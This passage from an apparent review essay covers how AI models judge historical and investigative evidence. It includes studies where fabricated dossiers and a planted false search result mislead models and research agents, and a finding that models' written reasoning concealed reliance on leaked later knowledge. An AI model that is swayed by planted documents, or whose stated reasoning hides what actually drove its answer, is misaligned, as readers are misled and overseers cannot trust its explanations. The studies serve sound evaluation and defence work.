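Wan and colleagues report that fabricated evidence increased belief by an average of 93%. Percentages are misleading on a scale that starts at 1, but the change is still large. GPT-5's belief rose from about a quarter of the way up the scale to almost three-quarters. When the researchers asked it practical questions, such as whether someone needed a vaccination, the fabricated evidence changed 29% of its advice.

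The first drafts of the lies had almost no effect, and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, but one round of revision changed the result. A test-writer who puts unrevised lies in a dossier may therefore find that every model spots them, and wrongly conclude that models are hard to fool.

Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous, with an average of 4.05 against 3.36 without it. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model builds on the evidence it receives and gives it more weight when the pieces fit together. Step-by-step reasoning also made the models in the dot experiment more open to influence, but in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment it helped models judge whether a new figure was closer to the truth. The results probably differ because a model can check a number against facts it remembers, whereas MisBelief removes the conflicts with known facts that such a check would find. None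 of these studies tested the leading reasoning models of late 2026, so the effect may have changed.

MisBelief also has the same weakness as the propaganda tests. Every claim in it is false, so a model that answered 1 to everything would get a perfect score. Some increase in belief may be reasonable, since a reader who can't trace a document or consult another one has little reason to doubt evidence that looks genuine. Human experts rated the fabricated evidence 3.79 out of 5 for credibility and judged 89.5% of the items credible.

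The proposed remedy has the same problem. A second model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about its author's likely intentions. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. The researchers checked that a model could detect the intent by having GPT-5 classify each item as supporting or opposing the claim, and it classified about 99% as supporting. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports it, and the experiment does not show that the warnings would leave trust in genuine documents intact.

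Basta and colleagues' design would fix this. Researchers could put equal numbers of true and false claims through the same rounds of revision, without telling the model how many were true, and measure how much its belief in each rose. The dossiers would also need some of the evidence that real archives offer for detecting a forgery, such as a provenance note, a letter from someone outside the group, or a register that should list the supposed author.

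## Long case files and searches with planted falsehoods

Most of the scenarios in these experiments fit in a few paragraphs, so the model has all the evidence in view. The surviving record of a real dispute can run to thousands of pages. A model reading it has to find the relevant passages, detect that a statement on page 40 contradicts one on page 900, keep track of who made each statement, and recognise when an expected document is missing.

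Finding a fact is also different from reaching a judgement. In the grain-store case, a model could find the lieutenant's unit in a single sentence. To judge whether soldiers set the fire, it has to combine the shopkeeper's letter, the fuel ledger and the cut logbook, because the answer isn't in any one sentence. A test can use very long documents and still require only facts like the lieutenant's unit.

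### Case files built by a program

RECON, the benchmark by Moharir and colleagues, mostly asks for judgements across documents. It has 1,604 questions on 24 invented criminal, medical and financial investigations. Each file is 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the longest are about the length of a novel. The researchers build a file in four steps:

1. A program creates a timeline of events and evidence, and records which conclusions depend on which evidence.
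2. It adds events that discredit some of the evidence, and pairs of witnesses whose accounts can't both be true. For each pair, it adds an independent source that settles who was right.
3. It works out the questions and their answers from these records.
4. A language model turns each entry into prose, such as a witness statement or a laboratory report, without changing the facts.

In one murder case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug while collecting it. This makes the fingerprint match to the suspect, Marcus Webb, worthless, but the chemical test that found cyanide is still valid. Two witnesses disagree about whether Webb walked from the library towards a clinic or sat in a café, and footage from a traffic camera near the clinic resolves the disagreement. The wrong options include believing the witness who spoke first and believing the one with the more impressive job.

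The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the middle column, models received the program's own records instead of the story. The human scores are based on the majority answer of engineering students, who answered only ten questions of each type.

| Type of question | Best model reading the story | Best model given the program's records | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two conflicting accounts is right | 27.8 | 88.9 | 70 |
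| Which conclusions survive when evidence fails | 18.2 | 81.8 | 50 |
| How a chain of evidence fits together | 18.2 | 77.3 | 60 |
| What would have happened on a different timeline | 23.5 | 41.2 | 40 |
| What several records show about a period of time | 20.0 | 33.3 | 80 |
| Simple facts about times and order | 35.3 | 23.5 | 80 |

The students had an easier task than the models that read the whole file, because they received only about a dozen relevant entries. Given the same entries, GPT-5.1 answered 46.7% of the questions correctly and the students 63.3%.

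Moharir and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to separate the causes of failure. The two models averaged 17.8% on the full story and 38.4% when they saw only the relevant entries, so the irrelevant text lowered their average by about 21 points. Presenting those entries as structured data instead of prose raised the average to 58.9%. The models still missed the other 41% of questions, even with exactly the right evidence in its clearest form.

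Other systems searched the file for excerpts and answered from those. Even when the search had found every entry they needed, they were right only 20.6% of the time, and their other answers were wrong or missing. When the search had missed at least one of those entries, they were right 1.3% of the time.

Some systems also lose track of who said what. Mem0, a program that stores information for a model to look up later, paraphrases the entries as separate facts and drops the headings that give their dates and authors. It scored 0.005 on questions about conflicting witnesses. A system that never answered would score 0, and GPT-5.1 with the whole file scored 0.319. The missing headings are probably not the only cause, since a rival program that returned some of the original text scored 0.012.

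RECON lets a model decline to answer but gives it little incentive to do so. On questions with six options and one correct choice, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.2 and declining earns 0. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more than one-sixth (about 17%) sure, so examiners can infer from an answer only that the model's confidence exceeded that level.

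The cases are also less like history because their answer key is certain. Every conflict has a source that settles it, so a model can do well by finding and accepting that source, without considering why a witness might lie. One question is whether a detective would still have written his notes on Day 9 if the damage to the mug had been discovered that day. The program's answer is no, because its records make the notes depend on the mug, but a real detective might have written them anyway.

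### What a search leaves out

Many archives are too large for a model to read in full, so a search program usually picks out the passages most similar to a query, and the model answers from those. In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) show how this selection can skew the evidence even when nobody is lying. They searched 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel* for material on how the public discussed computers.

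The vocabulary changed over those decades. Articles from the 1950s used the word *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"), while those from the 1970s used "Computer" and "EDV" (electronic data processing). When the researchers searched with the 1970s terms, 72% of the 50 closest passages came from the 1970s and none came from the 1950s. A model that received only those passages might conclude that nobody discussed computers in the 1950s.

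Combining the terms from all three decades made the results look balanced by decade, but only 4.2% of the passages came from 1950–1954, a period that accounts for 10.9% of the articles.

The search method also mattered. A keyword search found 163 readers' letters about computers and a search by meaning found 134, but only 21 letters appeared in both sets. One item from 1956 described workers shouting for the "rationalisers" to get out. It had a low similarity score because it didn't use the query's words, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it 9 out of 10 for relevance to hopes and fears about automation. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann caution that such ratings are judgements, not proof of relevance.

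The researchers address this by dividing the three decades into shorter periods and retrieving the same number of passages from each. This guarantees early sources, though it could exaggerate how much people discussed a topic in a period when few did. The historian chooses the periods and can see how that choice changes the results.

A search could also favour the side in a dispute whose documents share its vocabulary. Searching for "smugglers" and "arson" would find the grain-store communiqué and the newspaper that copied it, but miss the depot clerk's ledger, where the entry might be only "six drums issued". Retrieving the same number of passages from the government, the garrison and the townspeople would reduce this risk. A fixed dossier spares the model this problem only because the examiner has already done the searching.

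### One false document in a search

A research agent is a model that runs its own searches and decides when it has read enough. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested such agents on four invented internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility. The researchers removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions.

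Each agent answered the questions both with normal search results and with a false article added at the top of the first search's results. One question asked for the maximum fine for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. Four articles supported the correct figure of $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist, and attributed the lower figure to an early draft of the law.

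GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it, although it could still find all the truthful articles. Its use of the search and reading tools barely changed, from 6.45 to 6.61 times per question. In some runs, it read five or six articles about the fine, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. However, the human trial covered only 50 questions from one invented internet, and each participant answered the same question under both conditions. The researchers separated the two attempts and varied their order, but participants could have remembered a right answer from their first attempt.

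*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar test with newer models and 100 tasks. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, but an agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same supplier. The researchers then add a short trade-press review that names the wrong supplier.

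| Test | Model | Correct without the false document (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top search result too much, but their false article was always at the top, so they couldn't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions another benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

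The results in *DRNOISE* suggest that models also tend to accept an answer because it is stated directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer outright, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, even though the false review was still present.

GPT-5.4 could usually judge the evidence once it had all of it. When given every relevant record, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. When it had to search for the records, the false document made it stop sooner. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. The models in RECON did much worse when given the right evidence, but they were older and the questions they were asked often required longer chains of reasoning.

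A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. More specific instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64 or 67. GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim less often when it was presented as an anonymous forum post instead of a trade review, but still did so in 54% of the tasks it had solved when the claim was absent.

The grain-store case has a similar structure, since the communiqué states who lit the fire while the fuel ledger only gives a clue. But every planted document is false, as in the propaganda tests. A fairer version would include some accurate summaries and some falsified records.

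### Scoring how agents handle conflicts

An agent can get the right answer without noticing that its sources conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore uses a model judge to check whether an agent mentions a conflict or blends the sources into one conclusion. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) also tests whether agents spot conflicts, and its reference answers record whether independent sources agree.

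Some scoring methods make it hard to measure what an AI does after it notices a conflict. *ConflictScore* (2026) treats all documents as equally reliable, so a forged order would count as much as a genuine one. *LongSearchEval* (2026) gives its judge no separate verdict for conflicts that the evidence leaves unresolved. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on such conflicts, which its researchers made impossible to resolve.

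In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) reward agents for declining to answer when the evidence is bad. Their program replaces the search engine and writes a new document for each search. It separately controls whether the document looks trustworthy, is relevant and is true. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the product of the shares of documents that look trustworthy, that are relevant and that are true.

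If half the documents are false but all are relevant and look trustworthy, *ρ* is 0.5. An agent should then answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If every document is false, declining to answer earns the full point.

Several agents built on openly available models answered confidently even though their sources had obvious signs of unreliability, such as addresses from a list of fake-news sites. Believing these sources was not a factual mistake, because the program that made the documents look untrustworthy kept their facts accurate. A dossier test could use the same controls to make half of its disreputable sources truthful.

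### Noticing what is missing

A missing document, unlike a false one, can't be read and may leave no sign that it ever existed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on an easy version of this problem. It gave them an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

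The researchers scored the lists from 0 to 100, penalising both missed deletions and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2, but it scored 87.3 on poems and only 30.9 on code. Adding lines instead of removing them made the task far easier. The three models tested this way found the additions almost perfectly in poems and scored at least 86.2 on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a language model's attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to where a line has been removed. Consistent with this, marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and an agent that can run an ordinary file-comparison program would have little trouble with the task today.

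A file-comparison program needs an intact copy to compare against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judges' setup. When a note omitted a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

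The remedy was to list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The best ordinary judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. A judge prompted to make the list flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, although part of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning the researchers allowed it. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share this weakness.

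Inferring that someone destroyed a record is harder than either task. A historian studying the grain-store fire has no intact copy or transcript of the logbook. If the whole book had vanished, she could treat its loss as evidence only if she knew that garrisons kept such books. In the original dossier, someone cut out the pages but left the book, so the gap is as visible as a placeholder.

The listing method might still help. A model could list every record a garrison would normally have produced that week, such as a logbook, a duty roster and a fuel ledger, and check which are in the dossier. It would then need to judge why each of the others was missing, a step that neither Fu and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues tested.

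### What a historical dossier would add

Among the tests with planted false documents or conflicting accounts, only Shah and Ozgur's requires agents to state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%. They report that Brier scores got worse when they planted the false article. An agent that always said 90% and was right as often as GPT-5 would average a Brier score of 0.29 without the false article and 0.66 with it, while one that always said 50% would score 0.25 in both conditions.

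The others score answers or, in some cases, decisions not to answer. These scores can show that a false document misled an agent, but a wrong answer gets the same score whether the agent was 55% or 99% sure of it.

Even stated confidences are hard to compare when each agent chooses its own answer. If one agent is 60% sure that the fine is $2.5 million and another is 60% sure that it is $8.7 million, the two percentages apply to different claims. With a historical dossier, every model would state a probability for the same claim, fixed in advance, such as "soldiers of the garrison set the fire on purpose".

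The dossier would also include conflicts that no remaining source settles. In RECON, the right confidence is always close to 100%, because the program has supplied the decisive evidence. In the grain-store case, 80% might be the most confidence anyone could justify before the ministry's archive opened, and a model that gave 99% would be overconfident even though the claim turned out to be true.

Examiners could learn where a model goes wrong by giving it the same dispute in three forms: the five key documents alone, the same five among 2,000 pages of garrison paperwork, and an archive it has to search. If the model assigns the claim a probability of 0.8 with the five documents but 0.2 after its own search, it can weigh the evidence but failed to find it or stopped too soon. If it assigns 0.2 every time, it probably believed the communiqué, and a better search engine wouldn't help.

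## When the model already knows the verdict

Comparing a model's answers on different versions of a dispute is only informative if the model bases those answers on the documents. On Katyn it may not, because books, encyclopaedias and newspapers have reported since 1990 that the NKVD shot the prisoners. A model that learned from them can start with the right answer and then look through the dossier for reasons. This is called contamination, which means that the model saw the test question, its answer or later discussion of it during training.

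Mathematics benchmark writers can reduce contamination by writing new problems. Examiners who use real controversies have fewer options, because they need a verdict for the answer key, and the verdict on a famous dispute has usually been published.

### How the answer gets in

The truth about the Gulf of Tonkin could reach a model in four ways:

- The model has read that there was no attack on 4 August 1964.
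- It has read later scholarship, such as Hanyok's study of the intercepts, and so knows which evidence historians came to distrust.
- The examiner chose or worded the dossier with hindsight. Captain Herrick's cable might be included because historians later thought it important, and a question about "the alleged second attack" reveals that somebody doubts it.
- The model can search the web, where it finds an article about Hanyok's findings.

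A model's reliance on later scholarship is especially hard to detect because that scholarship supplies reasons as well as a conclusion. Published accounts of Katyn explain why the German cartridges prove little about who did the shooting. A model that repeated this explanation would score well on a rubric for source criticism without having weighed the evidence itself.

A search program that assembles a dossier can also introduce hindsight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date only became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" gave largely neutral results. Even if every page predates an event, the selection can still hint at it.

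Historians have the same difficulty. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget that the Second World War followed. Examiners could reduce the problem by including every document in a given file between two dates, or by having someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the documents. Neither method corrects for what archivists decided to keep.

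### What live search gives away

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often live search leaks later information. They took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer or settled part of it. For 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

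Some pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article listed a related story from December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which revealed the answer.

The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages with strong leaks. The clean pages barely helped, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The drop in score would be smaller across all questions, since many had no page that revealed the answer.

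Older questions leaked more, with later information appearing in more than 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with about 27% for 2025 questions. A date filter would help even less with Tonkin, because almost everything on the web about it was written decades later. Examiners who want to test how well a model searches should give it a closed archive.

### How much a partial memory is worth

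Even a vague memory of the verdict can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose an honest reading of the 1943 evidence would lead the model to give Soviet guilt a probability of 0.4, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If memory moves its answer halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls by 75%, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general formula. If memory moves a probability a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original. The penalty is the squared error, so it falls to (1 − *w*)² of its original value, and memory removes *w*(2 − *w*) of it. On an easy claim, where an honest reader would already say 0.9 and be right, the penalty is only 0.01, which leaves memory almost no room to improve the score. Leaks therefore inflate scores most when the truth was surprising and many people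 wrote about it, as with famous official lies.

The researchers tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They further trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these figures well but overestimated the improvement on the hardest questions.

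A simple remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). The models did better on questions settled before their training ended than on questions settled afterwards, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, which are closer to the subjects of historical controversies. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that such instructions are particularly unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question.

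Memory may not explain all of the remaining gap. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably because they knew more about the months near the end of their training. Li and colleagues offer a stronger comparison, between two models that answered the same questions from late 2024. The model whose training data extended past those questions scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204, although the two scored similarly on questions whose answers neither could have known.

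Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the leak. The models trained specifically to reason wrote explanations that were 98.8% free of later references, yet they had a larger gap than the other models (0.097 compared with 0.067). An answer on Katyn could likewise mention nothing after 1944 even though its probability was based on the documents released in 1992.

### Checking whether the documents mattered

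The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the dossier. Suppose a model judges 100 claims about famous disputes and 100 about obscure ones, and half the claims in each set are true. The examiner also reverses the key document in each dossier, for example by turning an order to shoot into an order to release. These results are invented:

| | Famous disputes | Obscure disputes |
|---|---|---|
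| Correct without the dossier | 92 | 52 |
| Correct with the dossier | 95 | 78 |
| Answers that changed after the reversal | 6 | 55 |

An examiner who published only the 95% score would give the model too much credit for careful reading, because the documents added just three correct answers, compared with 26 on the obscure disputes.

The model had only eight errors left to correct, so the small gain doesn't prove that it ignored the famous dossiers. The reversals are more informative. If the key document had determined the model's answers, reversing it should have changed many of them, but only six changed.

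Reversing a document also has a weakness, because a model that knows Stalin approved the Katyn shootings might reasonably conclude that a document showing him refusing is a forgery. Examiners would have to tell the model that the dossier may depart from real history, then score its answer against what the altered documents support. Removing a document avoids this conflict, and the change in the model's probabilities shows how much the document affected its judgement.

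Examiners need to repeat the check without documents for each new model. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark meant to have questions that models couldn't answer without the accompanying text. Llama-3.3-70B later scored over 26 out of 100 without that text, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

Comparing famous cases with obscure ones can also reveal when a model is relying on memory, provided the obscure ones are unfamiliar to it. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark built from historical books, avoids well-known authors and works. Its researchers removed names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in, and none of the 240 attempts was correct. But a model that can't recall a name in a passage may still know the events described. Obscure disputes may also be harder because they have fewer sources or involve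 less familiar institutions, so a lower score on them may not be entirely due to missing memory.

### Disguised names and places

Examiners can keep the real documents but change the names and dates. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) did this with five recent events, including a dispute over US tariffs and the forced sale of TikTok. It replaced every name and shifted all the dates in an event by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify the event, and the researchers released the disguised version only once all three had failed.

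Restoring the real names and dates raised the scores for the forecasting models' probabilities by an average of one point out of 100. Memory may have hardly mattered, or the models may have already recognised the disguised events, in which case the names would add nothing. The results from the three auditing models make the second explanation less likely, but they can't rule it out for every model tested.

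Disguising a case works badly when the story is distinctive. An examiner could rename Katyn and every person involved, but a model would still recognise it from the thousands of captured officers and the forest that two enemy armies held in turn. Moving the date by 180 days wouldn't help, and moving it by a century would leave the weapons and radio broadcasts out of place. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found models recalling past economic figures despite masking and instructions to respect a historical date.

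Hiding more detail makes recognition harder but also removes evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of two layoff announcements that mean different things about two companies but can become identical when placeholders replace the companies' names and the number of jobs. Hiding the size of a garrison or the rank of a witness in a dossier would remove evidence in the same way. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that began reasoning correctly and then reversed its conclusion because the numbers were missing. Other answers improved by accident, so examiners can't attribute the whole change in a score to memory.

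*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies the disguise during training, replacing names with placeholders throughout the training text so that a model can't connect facts to particular people, places or events. Such a model might learn how armies keep logbooks without learning who was guilty at Katyn. But because it would be specially built, its score wouldn't apply to the models people consult.

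### Invented archives

A model can't already know the verdict if the events are invented. Gu and colleagues wrote two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names, and asked questions that required combining facts from several documents. Without seeing the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one.

When the researchers supplied every document the models needed, the advantage of real names disappeared, and some models did better with the invented ones. Memory had apparently been interfering with their reading. The advantage persisted when models had to find the documents themselves, partly because the search program worked less well with unfamiliar names. A test that supplies a fixed set of documents would avoid the search problem. But the documents in this experiment didn't contradict one another,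 and a model has more reason to rely on what it remembers when sources conflict.

RECON and *Synthetic Web* use invented material for the same reason. Invented material lacks the historical context that source criticism depends on. Valla's objection to the "satraps" works only for a reader who knows what Roman officials were called. The cartridges at Katyn are misleading unless the reader knows that Germany had exported them. For an invented empire, the examiner would have to add a list of official titles or a record of ammunition exports, which would suggest where to look. The examiner could hide it among other reference material, but that would also test the model's ability to find things in a long file.

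### Records opened after training

A model can't have read a document that was still unpublished when its training ended. Forecasters already rely on this. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has models estimate economic figures before their official release, because models may have memorised figures that are already published. The historical equivalent is to have a model predict what an unopened file will show about the past.

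The cryptographic curve seeds are one example. Nobody published their origin until October 2026, so a model whose training ended before then would know the theories but not the answer. A tester could give it Solinas's recollection and the earlier arguments, and ask it to estimate the probability of a backdoor. The same test will be useless for models trained on coverage of the published origin.

Few such items exist. Li and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to have the most recent training data, which leaves the fewest clean questions for testing them. To compare several models fairly, examiners need records that opened after all of the models' training dates. A year's archive releases might provide a few good disputes, but measuring calibration requires hundreds of claims.

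Comparing a model's scores on records opened before and after its training ended can't by itself show contamination. Zhang and Stadie prove that this comparison can't separate memory from skill or from better knowledge of recent events, however many questions it includes. They recommend adding a second model that couldn't have been trained on any of the answers but whose scores otherwise vary with a question's age in a similar way. If both models' scores change by the same amount, the change isn't evidence of a leak. A much weaker model is a poor choice. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo made the apparent leak larger when the researchers used it.

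### Models trained only on old text

In a talk titled *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed building time-locked models to test methods of prediction and invention. A model trained only on data up to 2019 could forecast the pandemic as evidence arrived, and researchers could check its forecasts at once. He also imagined models whose training data stopped in 1900, 1600 or Roman times.

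He expected data and money to be the main obstacles. A modern model might need 50 trillion words, and training a leading one might cost more than $200 million. He suggested training a weaker model on clean old text and having it write more text in the same style. He also suggested training one model on text in date order and saving a copy at each cutoff, so developers wouldn't have to start again for every date.

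Several teams have since built smaller versions. Göttlich and colleagues describe Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich. Its cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger English model in *Introducing talkie*, and Liu (2026) presents a classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840*. The training text for *GPT-1905* ends just before Einstein published special relativity. The table gives each model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

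| Model | Intended cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 | 40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 |

Even talkie's training text is only about 0.5 per cent of Owain Evans's 50 trillion words, counting each token as a whole word.

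Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM's leaks include information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. *A Language Model from 1913* traces these two leaks to periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year their first volume appeared.

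Liu's first attempt failed because classical Chinese collections rarely date their books. A program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, mistaking the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given the names of the emperors' reigns up to 1840, the resulting model continued with the next one. Liu then had a language model re-date the books and deleted passages with obvious later references. A further audit found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

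Developers check a model's cutoff by measuring how improbable descriptions of events from different years are under the model. Liu ran Lüshi-1840 on court annals compiled in the twentieth century and divided its improbability score for each decade by a modern model's. The ratio rose from 0.95 for the 1790s to 1.10 for the 1830s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The rise began before 1840 because the main court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. So the check can't establish an exact cutoff year, and it also missed the late material that the audit had found.

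The TypewriterLM paper also asked time-locked models to explain 1,744 events, most of them from after the models' cutoffs. No model gave a correct explanation with the right year for more than 0.1% of the later events. But TypewriterLM did so for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie for 34.5%. A model that can explain so few of the events before its cutoff will seldom explain later ones correctly, even if text about them leaked into its training data.

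Conversation training can reintroduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of talkie started replying in numbered lists. TypewriterLM's practice answers were restricted to words in the historical source texts, plus a small set of function words such as "the" and "this".

The models are also weak. On easy school-science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. The language of the tests may explain part of the gap. When researchers rewrote another benchmark in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Poor scans also make training less effective. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions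 of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) leaves open whether historical models can ever match the reasoning of models trained on the modern web.

TypewriterLM can read about 8,000 tokens at once, enough for the five grain-store sources but less than a sixth of the shortest RECON file. A time-locked model may also have absorbed the propaganda of its period. The training data of a Ranke-4B model with a 1946 cutoff could include the Burdenko commission's report on Katyn, but not the Soviet admission of 1990. The model might therefore be inclined to blame the Germans before it reads the dossier. That would be reasonable for a reader in 1946, but examiners would still need to ask the model for its probability of German guilt without the dossier.

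A good score for talkie wouldn't show that the kinds of system people ask, such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, have good judgement. Time-locked models may be more useful for measuring contamination. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a modern twin with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web text. Examiners could give both models short dossiers on disputes from before 1931 that later records settled. Neither model's basic version is trained to answer questions, but examiners could compare the probabilities each assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, as Zhang and Stadie did with their own twins. The modern twin would probably do better overall. If its lead were much larger on famous disputes than on equally difficult obscure ones, the difference between the two leads would be a rough estimate of how much knowing the verdict helps.

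## Grading answers when historians disagree

Historians have never settled some disputes, such as who set the fire that gutted the German parliament in 1933, so a model has no agreed verdict to remember. Nazis and Communists both published propaganda about the fire, and witnesses changed their stories after the war.

### The Reichstag fire

On the evening of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, fire destroyed the main chamber of the Reichstag in Berlin. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch stonemason and former Communist, inside the building. He said he had set the fire alone. Hitler blamed a Communist plot and persuaded President Hindenburg to grant emergency powers. The police and the SA, the Nazi Party's storm troopers, arrested thousands of Communists and socialists.

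The government put van der Lubbe on trial with four Communists. One was Ernst Torgler, who led the party's members of parliament. According to the German historian Grashoff, Torgler had left the building 20 minutes before the fire broke out, and went to the police the next morning to prove his innocence. The court acquitted all four Communists and sentenced van der Lubbe to death.

In August 1933, a month before the trial began, Communist exiles and their allies in Paris published the *Brown Book*, a bestseller that blamed the Nazis for the Reichstag fire. Another document, supposedly written by the conservative politician Ernst Oberfohren, accused Hermann Göring and Joseph Goebbels of planning it. Fritz Tobias, an official in the interior ministry of Lower Saxony, later argued that Communist émigrés had forged this document. If he was right, it can't be used as evidence against the Nazis,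 but the forgery doesn't show that they were innocent.

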